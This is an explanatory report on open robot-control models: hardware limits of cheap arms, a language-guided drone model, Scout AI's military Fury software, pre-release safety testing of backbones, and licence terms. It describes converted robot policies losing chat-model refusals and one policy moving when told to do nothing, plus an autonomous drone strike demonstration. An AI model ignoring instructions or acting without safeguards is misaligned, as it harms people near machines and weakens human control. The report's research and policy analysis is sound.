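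The opposing view is that cheap robots can do only light work on a table. The SO-101 can reach about 41 cm and lift an estimated 0.5 kg, according to *OpenEAI-Platform*, which is too little for a full one-litre bottle of water. The motors limit the load. Waveshare lists the stall torque of the 12-volt motor, the most it can exert before it stops turning, as 30 kg·cm. At 41 cm from the shoulder, that would hold 30 / 41 ≈ 0.7 kg, and the arm's own weight uses up part of it.

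The SO-101 arm has five joints besides the gripper. An arm needs at least six to put its gripper at any position and angle within reach, so the SO-101 cannot make some grasps. Its sensors can detect movements of less than a millimetre at the gripper, but its printed parts bend, which limits how precisely it can repeat a movement.

Durability has improved. Mouser's *Seeed Studio Robot SO-ARM101 AI Arm Kits*, a distributor's page, says the earlier SO-100's wiring often came loose at the third joint and that the SO-101 fixes this. Users who build their own arms still have to do repairs and calibration that an industrial arm maker would normally handle or prevent through design.

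The lack of touch sensing probably also affects the results. Huang and colleagues' policies did better with soft objects such as bread and towels than with rigid blocks, which slipped or shifted when the gripper was slightly out of position. π0.5 folded the towel in all five attempts but stacked the blocks in only two of five. A policy that relies on cameras may not detect a slip until the block has visibly moved.

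The evidence suggests that hardware often limits what a $200 arm can physically do, but that its low price lets more people get started. Stronger hardware does not automatically extend what open models can do. In RoboColosseum, the five models that averaged between 37% and 82% on the SO-101 failed every trial on the G1 humanoid, where the limit is the policy rather than the body. Arms like the YAM fall between these extremes. They cost a few thousand dollars each, which a small company can afford, and π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of trials on the YAM. People who already have a suitable machine, such as a factory arm or a drone, don't need to buy one.

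### Publishing the arm with the model

Some developers now release a stronger arm design together with a model to control it. In *OpenEAI-Platform*, researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions published mechanical drawings, a parts list, motor-control code, a VLA and its training scripts. Their arm has six joints and a gripper. They chose the lengths of its segments by comparing the positions each candidate arm could reach with those that operators had used in recorded tasks.

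Cheap parts have play in the gears and bend under load, so the team relied on software to compensate. The controller calculates in advance the torque that each planned movement should need, then corrects the remaining error:

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) + τ_correction + τ_friction

Here *q* is the joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations. The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the arm's mass, the second accounts for forces that arise when several joints turn at once, and the third holds the arm up against gravity. The average error in joint position was 0.004 radians, or about 2 mm half a metre from the joint. When the team removed the advance calculation from a standard industrial version of the controller, acceleration errors grew about 70-fold.

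The arm's designers then fine-tuned π0 in the same way on three arms. It averaged 75% success on their own arm, and 71% and 64% on two commercial arms, the ARX R5 and the Piper. The designers ran the comparison themselves, and the gap between the top two is small, but the result suggests that an arm built from $790 of materials can match a more expensive one on tabletop tasks. The $790 is a laboratory's material cost rather than a retail price, and someone still has to manufacture the arm.

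The Shanghai team's own VLA uses Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as its backbone and was pretrained on public robot recordings before fine-tuning. It averaged 80%, and it matched π0.5 at folding a T-shirt but did worse on the other three tasks. Replacing the backbone with an earlier Qwen model cut the average to 51%. The backbone mattered much less in the Alibaba researchers' comparison in simulation, perhaps because the Shanghai team kept it frozen during pretraining, so a weaker one could not adapt.

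AIRSEAI, a project started by a robotics institute in Shenzhen, aims to make models and data work across different makers' robots. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the project had joined its AI organisation. The latest version adds camera-based touch sensing, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of cheap arms. The announcement gives no figures for use or performance. But the foundation belongs to no robot or chip company, so it offers developers who don't want to depend on NVIDIA an alternative home for shared tools.

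## Drones and weapons

The method that turns a language model into a controller for a robot arm also works for machines that fly or drive. The model outputs a path instead of gripper movements.

News coverage of drones and weapons often mixes up three technologies. Researchers have built models that steer a flying or ground vehicle to a place described in words. Some defence companies use language models to plan missions and send orders to vehicles. Many guided weapons steer themselves with image recognition or other guidance software and contain no language model. Jacobs notes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that armed forces already use automated targeting and guidance. A weapon that finds its own target is therefore not evidence that anyone has converted an open language model.

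### A drone that follows written instructions

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a model small enough to run on the drone itself. It adds a 200-million-parameter action expert to an 800-million-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-VL. The model receives the current camera image, the instruction, the drone's state and a record of the flight so far. It outputs the next 12 short movements, each with three numbers for the change in position and a fourth for whether to stop. The drone's flight controller follows this path and keeps the aircraft stable.

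All the training flights were simulated. The team generated about 72,000 flights in 13 virtual environments, including five university campuses and two disaster sites reconstructed from real images, and trained on some of them. GPT-5 wrote the instructions, along with questions and answers about views from the air. Two hundred people checked this material and rejected 40% of it. *OpenFly* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project involving several of the same researchers, used similar automatic methods to produce 100,000 flights.

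Simulated data probably works better for this kind of flying than for handling objects. A drone that flies to a building touches nothing on the way, so the simulator does not have to reproduce friction or grip.

Running the model on a small computer required two changes to the usual design. The first cuts the flow matching from π0's ten steps to one by starting from something better than random noise. The team sorted recorded flight paths into four typical shapes. For each new chunk, the model picks one shape, adjusts its length and turn to suit the scene, and adds a little noise:

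z = μ + αCε

Here *μ* is the adjusted path, *ε* is random noise, *C* describes how recorded paths of that shape vary, and *α* sets the amount of noise. The action expert then turns *z* into the final path.

The second change replaces earlier camera images with short summaries, each covering one stretch of the flight. This cut the model's input from 446 tokens to at most 218 and the action expert's computing time on the drone from 80 to 20 milliseconds. The table shows success rates over 1,100 simulated flights, measured before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

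| Version | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier images, start from random noise | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| Summaries, start from random noise | 53.5% | 59.5% |
| Summaries, start from a typical path | 57.1% | 57.7% |

When the model had one step, each change added less than four percentage points, which is under two standard errors. Together they added seven points, which is too large a gain to be chance. Starting from a typical path helped only in the one-step case.

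The finished model succeeded in 62.9% of simulated flights in familiar environments and 52.7% in new ones, where success meant stopping within 25 metres of the goal. DualVLN, one of four rival models the team trained on the same flights, succeeded in 38.9% and 36.7%. The team could compare the models only in simulation because none of the four rivals could run on the drone's computer.

Liu and colleagues then made 100 real flights with a commercial DJI drone that carried an Nvidia Jetson computer. Half of the instructions named one landmark and half named two to visit in order. The drone succeeded in 48 flights, which suggests a true success rate between about 38% and 58%. The team had used reconstructions of two of the four test sites in training, and because the success rate combines all four, it does not show how the drone did at the other two. Team members judged each flight by eye.

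This is much higher than the 13% maximum in RoboColosseum's blind trials, but finding a landmark is physically easier than grasping something. Much of the remaining difficulty was in stopping at the right time. Before the reinforcement learning, the simulated drone entered the goal area in 68.4% of flights but stopped there in only 57.1%.

### Dividing the work between a planner and a controller

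The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) estimates that stable flight needs at least 100 control decisions a second, compared with about 50 for handling objects. OpenFlyV2 produces a new path ten times a second and leaves the faster corrections to the flight controller. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover one metre between new paths. It would cover 25 to 50 metres between decisions at the pace of the general-purpose models that Berman and colleagues tested on a simulated humanoid.

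Developers therefore often give the language model a slower job, such as planning. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) describes systems in which the language model only plans, systems in which one VLA does everything, and systems that combine a planner with a reactive controller. UAV-VLA is a planner that turns satellite images and a written mission into waypoints, which a conventional flight controller follows. *UAV-CodeAgents* (2025) reports that CognitiveDrone, which has a separate reasoning module, reached 77.2% on tasks such as recognizing people and interpreting symbols. Those tasks test recognition and reasoning, so the score is not comparable to OpenFlyV2's 48%, which measures the ability to find a distant landmark.

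*NaVILA* (2024) applies the same division of labour to a walking robot. A vision-language model takes images from one camera and writes the next movement as a short phrase. A separate policy, trained to walk, turns the phrase into joint movements and keeps the robot balanced.

Adding more reasoning makes the timing problem worse. *Think Like a Pilot* (2026) notes that models that reason before acting make better decisions but struggle to respond in time during fast flight, and proposes a system with a slow part and a fast part. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model's output must also respect the aircraft's flight dynamics and avoid collisions, however well the model understands the instruction.

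### Scout AI and Fury

The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* lists military reconnaissance among the uses that systems like UAV-VLA could support, but gives no example of an armed force using them this way. Scout AI, a US company founded in 2024 by Colby Adcock and Collin Otis, openly builds language models into military systems. It uses the name Fury both for software that drives a single vehicle and for software that coordinates several.

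The driving software is a VLA that relies on cameras alone, according to *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025), a company statement published by ASDNews. The statement describes a "major contract" to install Fury on the US Army's infantry squad vehicles, after which the Army might buy up to $150 million worth. The Army's own notice, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025), puts the total awarded at about $15.5 million, shared among Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI. The Army planned to have soldiers evaluate the prototypes in May 2026.

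The Army then changed course, Breaking Defense reported. An industry official told the publication that the squad vehicle's deficiencies made it a poor choice for driverless use, and also mentioned safety risks and the low value of the contracts. Scout AI had said it planned to have another company, Edge Case Research, independently check its case that Fury was safe.

Scout AI (2026) published a filmed demonstration of the coordinating software, Fury Orchestrator, in February. A commander gave the software an objective for one ground vehicle and several drones. The software wrote a plan and waited for the commander to approve it. It then gave each vehicle a task in ordinary language, monitored the vehicles' video and position data, and changed the tasks as the situation developed. At the end of the exercise, a drone destroyed an unarmed truck.

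Fury Orchestrator works much like the code-writing planners of 2022. It reads the documentation for each vehicle's software interface and writes commands in the required format, while the existing flight and driving software stays unchanged. The physical actions available to the language model therefore depend on what the vehicles can already do.

A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission, according to Jacobs, who draws on Wired's reporting. Models with about 10 billion parameters ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. Adcock told Wired that the company retrains foundation models from large technology companies. OODA Loop, summarizing a TechCrunch reporter's visit to the company's training site, also says that Fury builds on existing language models. None of these accounts names the models. Retraining a model and running it on a vehicle both require access to its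 parameters. That access is easiest to get with an open-weight model, but a private agreement with a developer could also provide it.

Most of the evidence that the system works comes from Scout AI. The company says that nobody scripted the demonstration or steered the vehicles, but it names no outside observer. It also does not say how many attempts the team made, so viewers cannot judge the success rate from the film. The company expected to need at least another year of development before the system was ready for use.

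Scout AI's descriptions of human control also differ. In February it emphasized that a person stayed in the loop. In April, when it announced $100 million in new funding, it called the same kind of exercise a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission" (Scout AI, 2026). Jacobs reports that no human intervened in real time during the strike. Both descriptions could be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and then only watched. In that case, human control consisted mainly of checking a plan before the vehicles had seen the target.

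### What the language model adds and costs

A language model mainly lets a person describe a goal without programming a route. In Scout AI's system, it also lets one program use vehicles from different makers. OpenFlyV2 shows that a small backbone can be enough for a narrow version of this job. In 1,000 test cases, it located a described object in an aerial picture 67.1% of the time, against 61.6% for GPT-5.5. The test questions came from the same generator as its training data, which gave it an advantage. Its distance estimates were still wrong by an average of 47 metres. Liu and colleagues varied the memory and the starting path but not the backbone, so their results do not show how much the pretrained model contributed.

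The main drawback is the computer that the vehicle has to carry. At 16 bits per parameter, OpenFlyV2 needs about 2 GB of memory for its parameters, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 GB, and one with 100 billion needs about 200 GB. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would cut these figures by three-quarters. According to a company statement in Soldier Systems' *Scout AI Partners with Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions on NOMAD* (2025), the second version of Fury's hardware is over 90% smaller than the first, though the statement gives no absolute size.

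Running the model on a distant computer would save this weight, but Liu and colleagues note that a drone takes longer to complete its mission if it often has to slow down or hover while waiting for the next decision.

A builder can also keep the language software separate from the driving software. American Rheinmetall is developing four supply vehicles for the US Army under a two-year contract, according to the Truck News article *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*. Forterra provides the software that drives them, and a product from Primordial Labs lets soldiers give them spoken commands. In this design, a misunderstood command can send a vehicle to the wrong place but should not affect how it steers around obstacles.

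### How much the risk is new

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to develop military AI to stay competitive. But according to Jacobs, he also says it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely, since similar models sometimes fail at much simpler tasks such as online shopping. Other critics object that developers may have removed a model's built-in restrictions, and that a model could end up deciding, even indirectly, who or what is a legitimate target. Scout AI replies that its software operates under defined rules of engagement and follows the Geneva Conventions.

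Research results support Horowitz's concern. A drone that misses its landmark in about half of its flights is acceptable in an experiment but not as a weapon. Outsiders also have few ways to check such systems. A licence that bans military use is hard to enforce if nobody outside a company knows which model it adapted, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Evidence from vehicles already in service suggests that ordinary autonomy has had more practical effect so far. Forterra's driving software runs on more than 200 vehicles in active service, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026), which does not mention a language model. A company spokesperson said Forterra had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers from the front. These are the company's figures, but they reflect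 repeated use in a war, whereas Scout AI has shown one filmed exercise.

The US Army has also tested coordinated groups of vehicles with no reported use of a vision-language-action model. On 15 October 2026, four off-road vehicles from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, searched for targets at Fort Knox in Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that the system used satellite images to help find possible targets. A human operator could review what the vehicles found and decide whether to act. Scout AI says a main benefit of Fury is that one person can control many vehicles, but a single operator also supervised all four vehicles in this test.

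Military robots are also limited by more basic engineering problems that a better language model would not solve. In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested ground robots from six companies for carrying supplies and wounded people. Officials quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* said that some of the vehicles moved poorly over rough ground or carried their loads too high to stay stable. They also worried about shipping batteries across the Pacific and keeping them working in Arctic cold.

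## What backbone developers tested before release

Public accounts of Scout AI's system do not name the language models that the company retrained, but the backbones of research robots are easier to trace. OpenVLA started from Llama 2, π0.7 from Gemma 3 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 from Qwen3-VL. The developers of these backbones described their tests in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The table lists the tests related to safety or robots.

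| Backbone | Harmful or biased text | Weapons and cyberattacks | Robots or physical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Benchmarks of truthfulness, toxicity and bias; attempts by over 350 people to provoke harmful answers | Help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Not among the risks listed |
| Gemma 3 | Breaches of six content policies | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Not in the safety chapter |
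| Qwen3-VL | None reported | None reported | Five tests of spatial and physical reasoning, as a measure of ability |

None of the companies published an assessment of the harm a robot could do when controlled by its model, though they may have run other tests that they did not publish.

### The two versions of Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in a base version and a chat version, and most of the safety work went into the chat version. Annotators wrote hostile prompts in three categories: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. The people who tried to provoke harmful answers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They initially found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and 0.45 after several rounds of retraining. Meta called its findings on weapons "marginal".

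OpenVLA's backbone came from the base version of Llama 2, so it had none of the chat model's safety training. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 21% of the time, while the chat model produced none. Meta had deliberately left toxic material in the training data, partly so that the base model would suit more uses, and it advised people to add safeguards before deploying it.

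*Llama 2* comes closest to discussing physical action in its passage on tool use. The chat model could call a series of software tools without any training in tool use, and Meta asked other researchers to examine the safety concerns this raised. A planner that moves a robot by calling software functions relies on the same ability. SayCan and *Code as Policies* were already public when the Llama 2 paper appeared, but Google announced RT-2 that same month, too late for Meta to learn from it.

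### Google's PaliGemma and Gemma 3

Google designed PaliGemma, the backbone of π0 and π0.5, for other people to adapt. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) started from a base version of Google's Gemma language model and left out instruction tuning, the training that makes a model respond helpfully to requests. They fine-tuned the model for almost 40 tasks, including captioning and answering questions about satellite images, and noted that users could fine-tune it for other kinds of output. PaliGemma already gives an object's position in a picture as tokens, each standing for one of 1,024 coordinate bins. RT-2 and OpenVLA represent movements in much the same way.

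When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Physical Intelligence had already published π0's weights, and Google announced its own Gemini Robotics models that month. Google wrote that releasing Gemma 3 required understanding how people use such models "in the wild", but its safety chapter does not mention robots. Google's testers sent the model many hostile requests, and people judged whether the answers broke company policies on subjects such as hate speech, personal information and dangerous content. The testers also found that the model showed little knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

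Google tested the previous generation more extensively, including with hacking challenges, as *Gemma 2* (2024) describes. For Gemma 3 it ran a "streamlined set of evaluations", reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones.

This reasoning is plausible for knowledge of weapons, which probably increases with general ability. It is weaker for robot control, because Zhang and colleagues found that a backbone's general ability did not reliably predict how well it would control a robot. In a small experiment, *Embodied3DBench* (2026) replaced π0.5's backbone with two others and trained both versions on simulated LIBERO tasks. The version with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL learned faster and succeeded more often than the one with an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The smaller model also scored higher on the benchmark's questions about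 space and objects. Two backbones are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests developers might learn more about a model's value for robotics from spatial tests than from its size.

### Qwen3-VL and robots as an intended use

Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on pictures with labels such as "graspable" and "pressable", and on questions about which object to move first to reach another. It then compared the model with closed competitors on five tests of spatial and physical reasoning. The table gives scores out of 100 on three of them, with every model in its reasoning mode.

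| Test | Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 52.5 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 |
| RefSpatialBench | 69.9 | 45.3 | 23.8 | 36.5 |
| RoboSpatialHome | 73.9 | 63.2 | 53.5 | 47.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter version is small enough for a robot policy, and it beat both closed models on two of the three tests. Alibaba ran the comparison itself, and its competitors have since released stronger models. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* concludes by describing a future in which the model serves as an engine for AI agents that act in the physical world, including by "guiding robotic systems".

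The report's "alignment" section measures whether the model follows complicated instructions and whether it describes things that are not in the picture. Alibaba also removed potentially harmful examples from the training data, but reports no tests of misuse. Alibaba did consider the backbone's physical reach. It trained for it, measured the underlying skills and advertised them, but reported no assessment of the harm that might follow.

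### Training a model for misuse before publishing it

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight language models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that anyone can retrain a published model and concludes that an assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was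 below the level of risk the company calls High. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly extend what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, an existing open model scored about as well.

This work did not cover physical control, although the method would also apply to it. Turning Llama 2 into a vision-language model took at most 72 GPU-hours, and training it on robot recordings took another 21,500. At $2 per GPU-hour, a developer could repeat both steps for about $43,000, plus the cost of testing on real robots. If the model already handled images, the developer could start with a few dozen demonstrations, as researchers did with Qwen3.8-27B.

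The result would be harder to interpret. OpenAI could judge the biology and hacking scores by comparing them with o3's and with a defined level of risk, but none of the release papers sets a level of physical ability that would count as dangerous.

### Robotics in the companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities that call for extra tests or safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI checked gpt-oss for biological and chemical risk and for cyber risk. Google's Gemma 3 paper refers to the company's Frontier Safety Framework and describes dangerous-capability tests only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. Neither assessment included robotics as a category.

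This is weaker evidence than the full text of the frameworks, since a company may test a model only for the risks it thinks that model could pose. But it shows how the frameworks worked in practice for two major open releases. The developers' likely reason for leaving robots out is the scale of harm. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* refers to earlier tests for "extreme risks", and an arm fixed to a table can hurt only someone within its reach. That reasoning would not apply to a model that coordinates many vehicles at once, as Scout AI's software is meant to do.

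### Safety tests made for robots

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV, a safety benchmark for robots, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* in March 2025, the month of the Gemma 3 release. Semantic safety concerns whether an action is sensible given what the objects are and what is happening around them. A robot can avoid collisions and still do something dangerous, such as putting a towel on a hot stove.

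The researchers measured how several widely used AI models did on the benchmark. They also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules for a robot to follow. The software derived these rules from examples of undesirable situations instead of starting from abstract laws like Asimov's. It then revised the rules automatically, which tended to make them more general and could bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's.

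ASIMOV and its constitutions rely on language, so they suit a planner that reads rules and chooses among actions. They are harder to apply to a policy that outputs only movements, because it can't answer the benchmark's questions. Such a policy may also ignore written rules. In Guru and colleagues' experiments, telling a policy to pick up a hot pan by its handle had hardly any effect. VLA-Arena suits such policies better because it scores their movements against safety constraints.

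Developers of open robot models have reported little safety testing of their own. MIT's AI Agent Index lists none for OpenVLA, and Physical Intelligence's warning about π0 was about whether the model would be useful, not whether it could cause harm.

### Whether refusals survive conversion

Chat models can refuse requests in writing, but the backbones of the best-known open robot models had little of this behaviour even before robot training. OpenVLA's backbone had only the refusal behaviour that the Prismatic team added, and PaliGemma was built on a base model without instruction tuning.

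The conversion also removes the usual way of refusing. OpenVLA and π0 output movements for every instruction, so they can refuse only by staying still, and their training demonstrations show operators carrying out tasks. In RoboArena, an evaluator told π0-FAST to do nothing and it moved anyway. This one trial shows that the policy had not learned to treat staying still as a response, but it cannot show that the policy would carry out a harmful instruction.

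A builder who starts from a chat model may preserve more of its original behavior, especially by mixing image-and-text data into the robot training, as Lin, Arora and colleagues did. A model trained this way might still refuse a harmful request in writing, but it may not refuse to act on it, because it learned its movements from recordings that contain no refusals. To find out, researchers would need to give the same harmful requests to a chat model before and after it is converted to control a robot, and check both its words and its movements.

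A language model is more likely to keep its refusal behavior if it is left unchanged and used only to plan or write code. Even then, it may not refuse physically dangerous instructions. Meta found that Llama 2's chat version sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained words such as "bomb", which suggests that its refusals depended partly on wording. A harmlessly worded instruction to a robot can still be dangerous because of what is in front of the robot.

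### The harm that conversion adds

Release assessments left out physical control. Whether this left a danger undetected depends on what a model converted to control a robot lets someone do that they could not do otherwise.

A small policy such as ACT can learn a single task from demonstrations, so someone who wants a robot to repeat one harmful movement does not need a language model. Someone who wants to give a robot varied instructions can connect an unconverted model to it through software, as RoboColosseum did with frontier agents. A converted open model can follow varied instructions, runs quickly, and does not depend on any company's servers, but it still fails at most new tasks. At present, conversion seems to add little harm beyond what the alternatives allow, and a robot test would probably not have changed any of these release decisions.

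Google made a related argument about Gemma 3, predicting a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger open models were already available. The evidence that backbones are largely interchangeable supports this for robots, since a builder denied one model could use another. But every developer can make the same argument in turn, so each release looks harmless next to the previous ones and nobody assesses their combined effect. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models has the same limitation, although its tests for High risk did not depend on what others had published.

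The stronger objection is that a developer can test a backbone only with the robot data and training methods available at its release, while others can keep improving what they build on it. π0 and π0.5 both use PaliGemma, which Google released in May 2024, but π0.5 did far better on NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab tasks. Even a careful robot test of PaliGemma in 2024 would probably have underestimated what others could do with it a year later.

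Most of that improvement came from new recordings and training methods, so robot model developers are better placed than backbone developers to test for physical harm. They know which robots and skills are in the data and can repeat the tests for each new version.

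## What the licences allow

Meta published no test of Llama 2 as a robot controller, but anyone who downloads the model agrees to a policy that prohibits several physical uses, including weapons and heavy machinery. The policy limits robot builders only if it also covers models derived from Llama 2 and somebody can enforce it.

### From Llama 2 to OpenVLA

Different terms apply to OpenVLA's code and its weights. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets people use it for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. According to the README in OpenVLA's code repository, the weights derive from Llama 2 and are subject to Meta's licence. But OpenVLA's model card on Hugging Face, where people download the weights, lists every version of the model under MIT and mentions Llama 2 only as a component.

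OpenVLA's MIT label can't be right for the whole model, because its developers can license what they added but not Meta's rights in Llama 2. Under Meta's Llama 2 Community License Agreement, anyone who passes on the model or a derivative work must include a copy of the agreement. Using "any portion or element" of the Llama 2 material counts as accepting the agreement, and every user must follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy.

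At least one third-party copy of OpenVLA on Hugging Face repeats the MIT label and shows that the model contains Llama 2, but gives no notice of Meta's licence conditions. Meta would probably find it hard to hold someone who downloads that copy to a contract they never saw. It could instead claim copyright infringement, but whether copyright protects a model's trained parameters is unsettled.

The policy bans the use of Llama 2 for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Meta's examples include military and warfare uses, guns and illegal weapons, and "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery".

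It is unclear how far the ban extends to robots. Meta may consider every listed use dangerous, in which case Llama 2 could not be used to steer a forklift even in an empty warehouse. Or the ban may cover a listed use only when it endangers someone. Meta also doesn't define heavy machinery. A tabletop arm that lifts half a kilogram surely doesn't qualify, and a driverless truck on a public road is banned on either reading, but a UR5e industrial arm is harder to classify.

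Someone who buys a finished robot that contains Llama 2 is exempt from only one part of the licence, the rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The use policy still applies. The licence also bars using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A team that recorded OpenVLA's movements and trained a Qwen-based robot model on them might breach this term, although Meta probably wrote it with text in mind.

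If a user breaks the agreement, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to California courts. OpenVLA's developers cannot enforce the terms on Meta's behalf, and a person injured by the robot generally cannot enforce them either.

Under the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the use policy still applies, and the name of a derived model must now begin with "Llama", which makes the model's origin easier to trace. Llama 2 came without this naming rule, and OpenVLA's name does not show that the model was built on Llama 2.

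### Google's Gemma terms

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Gemma and the models people derive from it. The April 2024 version was the latest when π0 appeared that October. Google updated the terms in March 2025, the month it released Gemma 3, the backbone of π0.7. Both versions forbid the uses that Google lists in a separate policy.

That list, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, mostly concerns content such as spam, hate speech and sexual material. It has no clause on weapons, military use or machinery. Google bans "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which would cover using a robot to commit a crime, but a company that builds weapons legally could argue that nothing on the list applies to it. The list also bans tracking people without their consent, which could affect a camera drone or a home robot.

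Google has stricter rules than Meta for passing on its licence terms. A distributor must include the use restrictions in its own licence as an enforceable provision and tell later users about them. Under the April 2026 version, a model also counts as a derivative if its developer trained it to imitate Gemma's outputs, and API access counts as distribution. If the models in Physical Intelligence's new API build on Gemma, as π0.7 does, the company's customers should find Google's restrictions in their contracts. One catalogue lists π0.5 under Apache 2.0, but that label cannot remove whatever terms apply to the model's Google backbone.

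Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could do this for a model on its own servers, but a copy on a robot's computer need not connect to Google.

### Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's changing terms

Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL, the backbone of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, under Apache 2.0. A distributor has to include a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files it changed. The licence doesn't restrict how people use the model, and Alibaba cannot revoke it because it dislikes a particular use. A builder can add stricter terms to a modified version, but others can still use Alibaba's original.

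NVIDIA has moved towards this position in stages. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* model card limits the 2025 version to non-commercial use. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, park10 asked about putting the model into industrial robots. The reply was that nobody should deploy it in a commercial product, because of the licences on the training data, not safety.

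GR00T N1.7 allows commercial use, but NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts of its licence. In a developer guide, NVIDIA says it released the model under Apache 2.0, but the model card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License, as hrayo712 pointed out on Hugging Face in *License not Apache 2.0*. NVIDIA released *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1*, a version for moving apples with the G1 humanoid, under a third licence, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement.

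It matters which label is correct because the terms differ. NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025 requires users to follow *Trustworthy AI*, a short ethics policy that prohibits only unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance and harassment. The policy encourages developers to reduce harm to others but doesn't mention weapons or physical danger. The same licence covers *GR00T-H-N1.7*, a commercial version for surgical robots, where a wrong movement could injure a patient.

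The October 2025 licence also ends automatically if a user weakens a safety guardrail in the model without adding a similar one. Robot builders could trigger this unintentionally, because converting a language model into a robot model can weaken its refusals. It is unclear whether NVIDIA would count those refusals as a guardrail.

The Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released less than six months later, drops the guardrail clause and the ethics policy and makes the licence irrevocable, except for users who sue over patents or copyright. Users must still obey export and sanctions law, which can restrict who receives a product and what they use it for.

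The table compares the main licences.

| Licence | Clause on weapons | Clause on physical danger | Whether terms pass downstream | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (OpenVLA) | Bans military uses, guns and illegal weapons | Bans activities that risk death or injury, with heavy machinery as an example | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | Meta, in California courts |
| Gemma (π0, π0.7) | None | General ban on dangerous or illegal activities | Yes, as an enforceable provision in the distributor's own terms | Google, in Santa Clara County, California; distributors under their own terms |
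| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3-VL) | None | None | Only the licence text and notices | The copyright holder, over the notices |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, 2025 | None, beyond unlawful use | None, beyond unlawful use | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | NVIDIA, in Santa Clara County |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, 2026 | None, beyond export law | None | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | NVIDIA, in Santa Clara County |

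Two of the largest robot model releases of 2026, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Praxis-1, are under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict use. Runway explains its choice of licence for Praxis-1 by arguing that hardware makers need to run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms, and that US leadership in physical AI depends on more openness from American developers.

### Military use of Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for military use, despite Meta's ban on such use. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They trained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, which answers questions on military subjects. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was. ChatBIT produced text and did not control any machine,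 so the case is relevant to licensing but is not evidence about robots.

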